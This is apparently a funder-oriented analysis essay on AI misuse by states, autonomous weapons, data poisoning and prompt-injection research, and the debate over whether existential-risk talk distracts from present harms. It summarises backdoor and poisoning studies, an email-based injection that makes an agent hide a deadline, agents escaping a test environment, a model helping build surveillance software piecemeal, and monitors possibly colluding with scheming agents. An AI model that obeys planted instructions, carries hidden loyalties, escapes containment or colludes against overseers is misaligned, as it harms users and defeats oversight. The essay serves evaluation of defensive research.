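### The Geneva decision on autonomous weapons

On November 21, 2026, countries at a UN weapons conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they did not commit to binding rules, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set a 2026 deadline for starting negotiations. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed such negotiations before the meeting.

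Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The 128 countries that have ratified it decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that it might look inadequate. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

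A target date is some progress after more than a decade of talks. But any text will need the consent of Russia and the United States, so it will probably be weak.

Most countries already support binding rules on autonomous weapons, and another study showing that these weapons are dangerous is unlikely to persuade the few that don't. Funding research that makes an agreement easier to verify might help more. A country would be more willing to limit its drones if it could check that its rivals' drones also needed a person's approval before firing, and if inspectors could do this without learning how the rest of the drone worked. This is technically hard because a software update could remove the approval step overnight. Researchers have about two years if they want to influence the text of an agreement.

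Meanwhile such weapons are becoming easier to build. Anthropic found a small team in Russia using Claude to write software for a swarm of explosive drones. The team designed the drones' onboard model to select targets, including people, and trigger detonation without a human decision. It tested some of the software on real hardware. Anthropic thinks the team members were freelancers, not a state body, and it couldn't verify their claim of funding from Russia's defence ministry. A treaty might not bind freelancers directly, but it could deprive them of their most likely customers if those customers' governments complied.

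### Putting human misuse before rogue AI

In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded to the one-sentence extinction statement on the day it appeared. They argued that any harm people fear from a rogue AI will be "far more likely at a much earlier stage" from a "rogue human" with AI's help. This is presumably because a rogue AI would have to do everything itself, whereas a hostile government already has money, soldiers and weapons and needs AI only for what it lacks.

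They gave two more reasons to put present risks first. People can reduce these risks now, without waiting for an unpredictable scientific advance. And if a society won't do the hard work of dealing with the AI it already has, there is little reason to be confident that it could deal with more dangerous AI later.

Even if misuse comes before rogue AI, as the main argument for prioritizing it holds, it may be a much smaller danger. Suppose that AI-assisted misuse is certain to kill a million people in 2028, and that there is a 1% chance of a rogue AI killing all 8.2 billion people in 2040. The expected number of deaths is then 82 times higher for the rogue AI, although it comes twelve years later and probably won't happen. If the chance were 0.01%, the misuse would be worse. Misuse comes first in both cases, so the order can't settle which danger matters more.

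Lazar and colleagues also assumed that most people who signed the statement thought runaway AI was still a long way off. They wrote that if the signatories believed otherwise, the industry leaders among them should immediately shut down their data centres. This challenge was fair in 2023, but it is weaker now that some people inside the companies say AI could kill everyone within a decade and want governments to be able to slow its development. If misuse and AI takeover might come only a few years apart, there may not be time to deal with one before starting on the other.

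The claim that human misuse is "far more likely" is much more convincing about permanent dictatorship than about extinction. Plenty of rulers would like to stay in power forever. Hardly any government wants to exterminate humanity, because its own leaders would die too, whereas a rogue AI might not share their interest in survival. States might still cause extinction by accident, for example with an engineered pathogen. But research on state misuse has the best claim to lower existential risk when it addresses permanent dictatorship.

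### When misuse could become permanent

Dictatorships have ended so far partly because rulers depend on other people. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time employees and even more informants, so the state knew plenty about its opponents. But when around 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on October 9, 1989, the security forces let them pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

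AI could remove a government's dependence on people to carry out repression. Automated analysts can replace informants, and autonomous weapons would fire on a crowd when ordered to unless someone had designed them not to. *The AI Risk Spectrum* quotes OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who thinks AI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships".

Permanent disempowerment takes more than a concentration of power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts it has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available corrections fail. This is a useful test for grant applications. In Mali, Lakana 360 weakens one correction, judicial control of surveillance, but by itself it doesn't stop an army from changing sides or foreign governments from applying pressure. Even if one regime in Mali lasted forever, it would be a terrible loss for Malians but not for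 humanity's potential as a whole.

Permanent rule is an existential risk if it covers most of the world, and only a state or company with a large lead in AI is likely to achieve that. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how such a state or company might turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance, for instance by claiming sources of power that nobody has yet exploited or by shaping international regulation in its favour. Research on checks inside the United States, China and the largest AI companies therefore probably does far more to reduce existential risk than similar research elsewhere. Funders need not abandon Malians for this reason, but they should count the benefits of helping them as mostly near-term.

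Political scientists have long studied how rulers need armed forces to protect them but also fear being overthrown by them. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) applies this problem to AI, which can make a state more capable while leaving its leaders dependent on AI agents and the companies that provide them. One traditional defence against coups is to divide armed force among several organisations. The equivalent for AI works only if no single coalition can block every way of restoring lawful control.

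Suppose a government has three ways to regain control of its military AI. A court can order company A to cut off access, the legislature can order the model's maker to revoke access through A's computers, or the army can switch to a backup that also runs on A's computers. A can defeat all three safeguards by refusing to cooperate. If the government moves the backup to company B, anyone plotting to block all three would need the help of both A and B. Research that maps such dependencies costs little compared with training a model, and a government could use it to find where its safeguards share a weak point.

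The same paper warns against preparing only for military coups. Elected leaders who gradually expand their own powers now erode democracies more often than coups do. Rules on who may give instructions to the government's AI systems, with records that courts and legislators can inspect, would help against both.

Limits on military use are also highly relevant to existential risk when they keep people in a position to refuse orders. A rule that a person must approve each lethal strike protects civilians now, and it would make it harder for a small group to control a country with machines alone. It could also reduce the risk of AI takeover. Someone who uses AI to seize power has to give it control of weapons and push aside the people who might have stopped it, which would make a takeover much easier for an AI with aims of its own.

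Finding models that secretly serve one person also has clear value for both aims. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that black-box tests mostly missed a hidden loyalty to a politician, while checks of the training data did better.

Other work mainly reduces present harm. Exposing fake influencer accounts, warning the targets of a hacking campaign and helping dissidents secure their phones all protect people, but it is hard to see how any of these would prevent a permanent world dictatorship. How much surveillance research reduces that risk depends on the project. Helping one journalist avoid detection does little to reduce it, but persuading a leading AI power to require warrants for AI analysis of its citizens' communications might reduce it a lot.

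Research on existential risk can also make state misuse worse. Alignment methods that make AI reliably obey its owner lower the risk of takeover, but a dictator also needs AI that obeys its owner. Lazar and colleagues worried that the regulations industry leaders were proposing against rogue AI would further entrench those leaders' power. Spreading the technology widely isn't necessarily safer, because dangerous uses become harder to monitor, and Mali's government could run its surveillance platform without Anthropic because other models were available. Funders of alignment research should therefore also pay for work on what an AI system should refuse to do even for its owner, and on who gets to decide that.

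### Restraining a state that owns the system

Safeguards work best while a government depends on somebody else's model, but even then they can fail. Anthropic reports that Claude refused explicit requests from Iranian security units for profiling and propaganda but often helped them write surveillance software. One likely reason is that much of this software looks like ordinary database or web programming when a user asks for it piece by piece. Better detection would make such projects slower and more expensive, but it might also drive users to open models. Axios reports that Anthropic has seen some banned or frustrated actors make that switch.

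Once a state has its own copy of a model, it can switch off the monitoring and retrain the model to stop refusing. A rule like the warrant control in Lakana 360 is easy to write into software, but whoever administers the software can remove it. Technical research cannot change that when a government's leaders, courts and security services all want the same thing.

Most governments are less united than that, and technical work can strengthen the people within them who object. A judge who suspects illegal surveillance needs records that the intelligence service can't secretly alter. Legislators who ban fully autonomous weapons need a way to test whether the army has obeyed. Such tools restrain a state only if someone has the legal authority to use them and is independent enough to do so safely, so funders should pay for legal and institutional work at the same time.

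Outsiders have some influence too. A supplier can refuse to sell, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon, although the government can punish it or find a more willing supplier. Other countries can agree to restrain themselves only if there are inspections. Where neither works, researchers can still help the people the state is watching by making their phones more secure or warning them early of an attack.

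All these forms of restraint are easier to establish before a government automates its security forces than afterwards. If a government had already replaced the soldiers who might refuse an order and the officials who might leak it, nobody would be left to use a new inspection tool. This is a better argument for urgent work on checks in the leading AI powers than the claim that human misuse will come before rogue AI.

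## Judging research on model manipulation and adversarial attacks

A government that owns an AI system can order it to do harm. An attacker who doesn't own one has to subvert someone else's, either by tampering with it during training or by tricking it once it is in use. Research on these attacks protects people who use AI now. Whether it will also help control far more powerful systems depends heavily on the project, and companies would pay for many of these projects anyway.

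### Tampering with training and attacking a finished model

Model manipulation usually happens before anyone uses the model. Companies train language models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can post. An attacker can write pages meant to train the model into an unwanted behaviour and hope the company collects them. Someone who obtains a trained model can also alter its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and pass on the altered copy. The usual aim is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so ordinary tests tend to miss it. Every copy of the model has the same backdoor.

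An adversarial attack exploits weaknesses a model already has, without changing the model. Sometimes the attacker is the user, who words a request so that the model gives help it should refuse. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the model will read on a user's behalf, such as an email, a web page or a code file, and the user may never see them. The model receives the user's request and this material as one stream of text and has to work out which parts to obey.

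A chatbot that follows a planted instruction gives a bad answer, which the user may notice. An agent with tools can delete files, send money or give away a password. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a case in which a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. One marketing email instructs the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline. Such weaknesses affect more than one product. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) reports that in July four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, all through the same flaw.

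The problem is older than language models. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to see could make a program mislabel a photograph. Researchers then proposed many defences. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recent ones and got round six completely and a seventh partly. Those defences are now mostly of historical interest, but it is still true that a defence may stop every known attack and then fail once attackers adapt to it.

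### How many poisoned documents it takes

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data to poison a model. That was reassuring, because larger models train on more text, so the attacker would have to write more. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights), and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models in all, three for each combination of settings.

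The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. If the attacker had needed 0.1%, the share used in earlier work, they would have had to produce about 155,000 documents of the same length. One person could produce 250, so the attack is more practical against large models than it had seemed.

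Gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, and Anthropic stresses in its summary that the study covered simple backdoors and low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor survives realistic post-training, when a company teaches a raw model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In a side experiment with a different backdoor, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

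*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) addressed both gaps. The researchers trained three smaller models, of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on the same amount of text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. When the trigger occurred naturally in the user's request, the attack worked on 13.1% of test requests for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. The poisoned agents performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, so testing their abilities did not reveal the backdoor.

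Hu and colleagues' 92.7% is the share of requests for which the agent obeyed the attacker at least once in 32 tries. A model that obeyed on only 8% of single tries would score about 93% by this method. The method is fair if an attacker gets many chances, but the result doesn't mean that the agent obeys nine times out of ten. When the attacker had to plant the trigger in material that the agent reads, the largest model's figure was only 10.5%.

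The attack also took far more than 250 poisoned documents, as the 0.1% amounted to about 500,000. With 2,500 documents, the planted trigger worked on 1.4% of requests in a single training run. These results therefore don't support quoting 250 as the number needed to put a dangerous backdoor into a finished agent. The rise with model size is more worrying, because leading models are many times larger than any that Hu and colleagues trained.

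Some evidence suggests that backdoors are less durable. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor during fine-tuning, an early stage of post-training. Further training on clean examples of preferred answers switched it off. But the same kind of training had almost no effect on the backdoors that Hu and colleagues had planted earlier. It is too soon to say whether post-training removes backdoors.

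### How well agents resist hidden instructions

Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition on the security company Gray Swan's platform to measure how well leading models resist hidden instructions. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the final answer. About 3% of attempts succeeded overall. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

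Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn with the agent. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, whereas someone who plants instructions on a web page usually doesn't know what the user has asked. But a busy agent may read thousands of outside texts a day, and an attacker can keep trying.

An attack's success rate can depend heavily on the number of attempts and the setting. VentureBeat reports on tests of Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. In a system with a graphical interface and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6%. Safeguards reduced the latter rate to 57.1%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, an attacker would be almost certain to succeed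 within 25 tries, so some targets evidently resisted all 200 attempts. A funder who sees a single success rate in a proposal should ask how many attempts it covers and in what setting they were made.

Newer models resist attacks better. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On Gray Swan's test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

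*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of models, 19 in all, including older and smaller ones, in more than 41,000 attack runs. The attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, ranging from 3.2% to 41.9%. These results are worse than the competition's, but the figures aren't comparable because the models and tasks were different. The comparison of defences is more useful. In a set of runs where attacks had succeeded 58.2% of the time, separate filter models lowered the rate only to about 44%. Adding warnings to the agent's own instructions lowered it to 14.3%, though some models then did their real tasks less well.

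### What might carry over to more powerful systems

One argument for carry-over is that stronger models share these weaknesses. In the competition, models that scored higher on difficult science questions were only slightly less vulnerable, and the correlation (−0.31 on a scale from −1 to 1) could easily have been due to chance. Nguyen and colleagues found a similarly weak link. Attacks that had beaten the most resistant model also worked on each of the other models, with success rates ranging from 44% to 81%. One group of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Dziemian and colleagues infer that the weakness comes from something the models share, such as the way they learn to follow instructions.

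A weak correlation with capability also means developers can make progress if they try. On the same set of attacks, the success rate fell from 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 16% for Gemini 3 Pro. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay on how AI could go badly wrong, predicts that systems will become more resilient to such attacks over time. The evidence supports a modest version of the argument, that these weaknesses won't disappear just because models get smarter but may well shrink if developers work on them.

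The stakes would also be much higher with a more powerful system. Suppose a company lets AI agents do most of its research, including training their successors. An outsider who hijacked those agents might put a backdoor into the next model without ever having built a powerful AI. Most hijackings would still do damage that people could repair, such as a long blackout. But the harm could become existential if nobody could stop the hijacked system, or if the backdoor gave one person lasting control over the AI that a leading state's army and police depend on.

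Less severe attacks might contribute to the accumulative kind of disaster that Kasirzadeh describes. In an example from the 2030 essay, terrorists use AI for a serious but not catastrophic attack, a frightened US government restricts new models, and the secrecy that follows contributes to a race with China. Preventing the attack would remove one step in this sequence. A funder would find it hard to quantify how much that matters, since many other shocks could start the same sequence.

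Researchers in this field can also check their results quickly. A team with a new defence can invite hundreds of people to try to break it next month, whereas a team with a theory about superintelligence may wait years to find out whether it is wrong. Quick checks help researchers drop bad ideas sooner. They also make it likely that AI will take over much of this work early.

Research on limiting what an agent can do, whatever the reason for its behaviour, is the most likely to carry over to existential risk. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they run, giving it few permissions and asking a person to confirm risky steps. A check that blocks payments to unknown accounts works against hidden instructions and backdoors, and would also work against an agent seeking money for its own purposes. In July, however, OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked test environment,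 so researchers should test such limits on agents that are trying to escape. That test is harder to pass than one using a malicious email, and more relevant to takeover.

Researchers can also use backdoors to practice finding hidden aims. A model with a backdoor resembles the deceptive AI that many safety researchers fear, because it behaves well until some condition holds. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into models and showed that the backdoors could survive safety training. A method that finds planted backdoors by examining a model's internal computations might also find bad aims that arose by accident. But accidental aims may look quite different inside the model, and researchers have no record of them to check their findings against.

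### Limits on carry-over

Many defences are fitted to today's models and today's attacks. Dziemian and colleagues point out that adaptive attacks have easily got past defences that had reported attack success rates of zero. They concluded that fixed tests go out of date quickly and planned to repeat the competition with new scenarios and models. Collecting more attacks may not help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, describes research in which training on more known attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times.

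Companies also have strong commercial reasons to do this work. Few customers will connect an agent to their bank account if a stranger's email can take it over. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes repeated rounds of the Gray Swan competition since late 2025 and a new three-week contest that pays people who find hidden-instruction attacks on commercial agents. The AI company Reflection is sponsoring the new contest with other leading developers. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how poisoned datasets and model files can hijack coding agents, comes from a team at Microsoft, which sells security software. A grant for similar work may just replace money that a company would have spent.

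But commercial incentives support only part of this research. A company gains much more from protecting its own customers than from publishing a method its rivals can use. It also has little reason to look for a backdoor that its own executives might want. After the competition, the organisers gave each company the attack data on its own models and gave the full set only to the British and American government institutes. Independent researchers would need similar access to compare all the models, and a grant alone can't provide it.

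The deepest objection is that a model can be secure against outsiders and still have bad aims of its own. A superintelligence that wants to take power would be dangerous even if nobody could trick it with an email. Anthropic's evaluation of its model Mythos 5 illustrates on a small scale how resistance to hijacking can improve without a similar improvement in alignment. The model achieved the best result recorded up to then on Gray Swan's test, but in alignment tests it behaved only about as well as the earlier Opus 4.8.

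How much this objection matters depends partly on what sort of misalignment future models have. The 2030 essay argues that current failures are "bounded", meaning that a model may cheat at a task or pursue it too eagerly but doesn't secretly work towards an unrelated goal. If that continues, developers can use one AI to watch another, and monitors built to catch hijacked agents will also catch many misaligned ones. If future models scheme, the monitor and the agent might cooperate against the people who rely on them. The essay doesn't rule this out, and a funder who considers it likely should give much less credit to defences that depend on an AI monitor, and more to ones that a person or a simple program can check.

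Making agents hard to hijack could do some harm, because companies will probably then give them more access, and sooner. That is mostly good for customers, but an agent with bad aims of its own would have more power to act on them.

### Four questions for a proposal

A funder can sort most proposals by asking for four things:

1. Present harm. Who is suffering from this weakness now, or is likely to within a few years, and how badly? A successful attack in a laboratory shows that harm is possible. Records of thefts or leaks show how much there is.
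2. Expected life. What change would make the result useless? Applicants can try their method on models from two years ago as well as on the latest ones. If it works on only one generation, it will probably fail on the next.
3. Existential scenario. Through what chain of events could this weakness contribute to an existential catastrophe, and which step would the project interrupt? "Powerful AI must be secure" isn't a chain of events.
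4. Other funders. Who would pay for the work anyway, and how much later? If a company would do it six months from now, the grant buys six months of protection, plus whatever the company wouldn't have published.

A project doesn't need a good answer to all four questions. One that prevents a lot of present harm can deserve funding without an existential scenario, as long as the applicants don't claim one. A project with no present benefit needs a much more convincing scenario. In either case, it counts heavily against the grant if the results are likely to be useful only briefly or if a company is eager to sponsor the work.

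### A project on poisoned data

Suppose a university team asks for two years of funding to develop a test that finds backdoors in a finished model when nobody knows the trigger.

Its evidence of present harm is fairly weak, because Souly, Hu and their colleagues all poisoned their own models. The applicants could point to small firms that download free models and can't inspect the training data, but they should admit that nobody has good figures on how many of these models contain backdoors.

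How long the test will stay useful depends on its method. If it looks for the writing style attackers use in poisoned documents, it will work until they change that style. If it examines the model itself, it could remain useful for as long as companies build models in roughly the present way. Since larger models seemed to retain backdoors better, the team should show that its test still works as models grow.

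In the existential scenario, someone plants a secret loyalty in a model that later helps to run a leading state's security forces or to train its own successors. An inspector could test the model for such loyalties before the army or the company accepts it. But black-box tests mostly missed the secret loyalties in Lamerton and Roger's experiments, which suggests that existing checks aren't good enough.

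Companies will probably fund some of this research. Anthropic took part in the study by Souly and colleagues, and its fellowship programme supported several of the researchers on the study by Hu and colleagues. But a company has less reason to develop a test that outsiders can use to check its models, including for something its leaders put there. The grant would do most good if the team agreed to publish a test for independent inspectors.

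The project is a good candidate, and the funder can limit the risk by paying in stages. In the first six months, a separate team could plant backdoors in 20 models, leave 20 others clean and ask the applicants to tell them apart. Suppose they identify 18 of the 20 backdoored models and wrongly flag one clean model. That would be impressive, but if only one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, those error rates would produce about 55 false alarms for every backdoor caught. The test could help inspectors decide which models to examine more closely, but it couldn't prove that a model was compromised. The second stage should therefore aim to reduce false alarms.

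### A patch for a single product

Another team wants to find and fix hidden-instruction attacks on one company's shopping assistant. The present harm is easy to establish. Suppose thieves use such attacks to steal from 300 customers a month, and the fix would work for six months, until the company replaces the model. At first sight, the project would prevent 1,800 thefts.

But the company is losing customers and would probably fix the problem itself within two months of learning about it, in which case the grant would prevent only 600 thefts. The funder could get most of that benefit for almost nothing by telling the company about the attacks, or by sending the team to a contest that pays for such discoveries. The applicants can't name a plausible existential scenario either, because nobody would learn how to control a superintelligence from a patch for this assistant. The funder should turn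 the project down, even though the harm is real.

A few changes to the proposal would alter that judgement. The team could design a way to limit what any shopping agent can buy without its user's approval, test it on several companies' products and publish the results. That work would stay useful after any one model was replaced, and it might help to restrain agents with bad aims. Or the team could work on a free tool that volunteers maintain and hospitals use to handle patients' records. No company would have much reason to pay for the repair, so protecting those patients could be enough to justify a grant, even if the patch lasted only six months.

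## Checking whether attention to existential risk takes resources from present harms

Many critics think talk of extinction makes it harder to find money for work like the hospital tool. This is the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention or resources for present harms. Crawford and Calo argued for a version of it in 2016, as did *Nature*'s editors in 2023. People raised it again in September 2026, after Coxon and Hubinger posted their warnings.

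People who say that attention to existential risk takes resources from present harms may mean that the public stops worrying about biased software or fraud, that legislators neglect bills on these harms, or that grants and young researchers go to existential risk instead. We can't infer much about one of these from evidence about another. For example, public opinion is weak evidence about where research grants go, because voters don't award them.

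### How critics put the charge in 2026

Gebru is the most suspicious of the companies' motives. Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) reports her view that Musk, Altman and Amodei market their products as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" instead of discussing how unreliable the products are. She thinks they lobby to regulate themselves so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. She calls this "regulatory capture", which normally means that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it.

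Duran (2026) interviewed Gebru a month later in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*. Gebru said the warnings contain a "coded message" that AI will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She linked the latest warnings to the defence contracts OpenAI and Anthropic want and to their plans to sell shares to the public. She also said the companies were now using the same warnings as an excuse not to sell shares. Both may be true, but if warnings serve the companies whether or not they sell shares, it is hard to think of an observation that would count against her theory.

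Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that an insider who warns that a product could end humanity also implies that it is important enough to deserve unprecedented investment. Lennard's *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) argues that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

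The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks at least some of the leading AI companies believe their own warnings about existential risk. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he argues that a decade of such talk has made these companies richer and more powerful, because venture capitalists "toss in billions more" after each alarm. He also estimates that the people he calls doomers have raised perhaps a billion dollars without producing a working solution to the problem they fear.

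Even if his estimate is right, the billion dollars took resources from work on present harms only if some of it would otherwise have gone to that work. A donor who would otherwise have funded pandemic research took no money from research on biased algorithms. The claim about venture capital needs evidence too, since investors also had ordinary commercial reasons to put money into AI.

The science writer Philip Ball doesn't consider the warnings purely cynical either. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) cites Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who thinks claims about extinction may create a smokescreen, whether or not anyone intends it. Ball thinks the smokescreen hides problems that urgently need legislation: fraud, AI-generated child abuse images, violations of artists' copyright and deepfakes that subvert democracy.

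Ball also worries about who gets the blame. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, many reports said OpenAI's model had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had turned off safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and that its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. People who hear only the first account may want research on the aims of machines, while those who hear only Mitchell's may want better security and a penalty for OpenAI. In a longer essay, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball complains that the industry has been setting the terms of debate for years and that few journalists know how to question them.

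Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, makes the mildest version of the charge. "Obviously we should worry about the apocalypse," he told Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, but he complains that the subject leaves no room for anything else. He wants governments to encourage employers to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them, and people to discuss what AI is doing to schools and could do for health care.

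For someone dividing a budget, the effect of the warnings matters more than their sincerity, because an honest warning could pull money away from work on fraud and a cynical one might not.

### How finite attention could cause displacement

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in July 2023 by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gives the clearest account of how distraction might work. According to them, governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose among them. Attention is also limited, and because people take cues from each other about what deserves it, a whole society can end up concentrating on one subject. They argue that extinction is so severe in theory that it could distort public understanding, research funding and regulation all at once. Agüera y Arcas works at Google, and the other three writers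 are two computer scientists and a mathematician in Montreal.

They compare extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, which could also wipe out humanity. People spend relatively little on preventing one, because a strike is unlikely and a major effort would take money from more pressing problems such as climate change. The comparison holds only if extinction by AI is similarly unlikely. Astronomers can estimate how often large impacts occur from craters and from asteroids they have tracked, but nobody has comparable records for AI.

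They also describe rules that could work against each other. A government might restrict the open release of models to stop a dangerous system from spreading beyond human control, but this could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. A funder might require researchers to fill in a questionnaire about how their work could contribute to extinction, and the researchers might then think less about whether their results are reproducible or their models are biased. Conflicts like these are easier to check than competition for attention, because anyone can read a bill and work out which other policies it would obstruct.

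Even if attention is limited, attention to existential risk doesn't have to come from present harms. Suppose a newspaper always runs 20 technology stories a week, five of them usually about surveillance or biased software, and a scare about extinction leads the editors to add four stories. If they drop four reviews of new phones, coverage of present harms stays the same. If they drop four of the stories on surveillance and bias because they feel they have already covered AI risk that week, only one is left. The scare might also make the editors more curious about AI, so that they drop six phone reviews and run seven stories on surveillance and bias.

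Richards and colleagues accept that talk of rogue AI draws policymakers' attention to AI safety, and they don't want research on existential risk to stop. Some of that research, such as work on detecting manipulation by AI, would help people right away. But they believe that making existential risk a priority could impair work on known harms, while "the converse is not true".

The claim that attention to existential risk takes resources from present harms, but not the reverse, is hard to accept as it stands. A legislature with time for only one AI bill has to drop the other, whichever it picks, and some people who fear an AI takeover complain that arguments about bias crowd out their own concerns. The asymmetry would make sense if work on present harms also lowered existential risk, because doing that work first would then sacrifice nothing. Research on limiting what AI agents can do seems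 to help fairly well with both, but correcting court software seems to do almost nothing to lower existential risk.

### The argument premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues turned the distraction hypothesis into a formal argument so that they could test each part. Uuk's employer, the Future of Life Institute, has a stake in the answer. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

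1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. It lets technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
3. It leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks.
4. It leads politicians to concentrate their proposals for new laws on future AI.

The second premise is that talk that has these effects distracts people from dealing with the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so Swoboda and colleagues check whether each effect happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

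Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, did rise nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion. But they know of no evidence that warnings caused the rise, and they suggest that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. ChatGPT probably explains most of the investment, since investors could see that people wanted to use it. Marcus could still be right that warnings added something. The extra investment could also pay for work on present harms, if companies chose to spend it that way.

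They point out that academics, politicians and people from civil society signed the 2023 extinction statement alongside executives. Executives already had influence because they had money and power. Tobacco and energy executives had it too, and they typically used it to play risks down. But this comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because a warning can advertise AI in a way that it can't advertise tobacco. An AI system that could supposedly destroy civilisation also sounds capable of doing an accountant's job, whereas the danger of cigarettes doesn't help sell them.

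The evidence against the third effect is thin. In February 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline. This shows that a company will deal with a present harm that embarrasses it in public, but it doesn't show what the company's lobbyists discuss with legislators. A 2024 complaint from OpenAI whistleblowers is more useful. They alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to keep staff from alerting regulators to safety risks, which would make little sense if it wanted everyone to be afraid. Swoboda and colleagues add that frightening people on purpose would be risky, because frightened voters may demand strict rules immediately.

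On politicians, they cite President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills against deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk from the largest models, so he hadn't lost interest in present harms. But legislators had already spent months on the vetoed bill, and their time is one of the resources that critics say is scarce.

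In their view, the second premise fails because one subject can sometimes gain attention without another losing it. Thinking about extinction may lead people to consider many ways AI could go wrong. They concede there could be some trade-offs. For example, someone who worries about AI takeover may think that removing prejudiced text from training data achieves nothing, even though it matters to people concerned about discrimination.

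Swoboda and colleagues conclude that claims of distraction are "largely unsupported". That is fair for the four effects, but Mollick's complaint and the account by Richards and colleagues don't depend on those effects. They require only that the subject is frightening and attention is limited, which would be true even if executives kept quiet and investors stayed away. Swoboda and colleagues address this simpler version only in their reply to the second premise, where they use data that Grunewald collected in 2023. Their paper and his data therefore shouldn't count as independent evidence.

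### Three experiments with frightening headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about public opinion by showing people headlines about extinction and measuring whether they then worried less about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody could take part twice. The researchers preregistered all three experiments, recording their hypotheses in advance so that they couldn't choose a convenient one after seeing the results.

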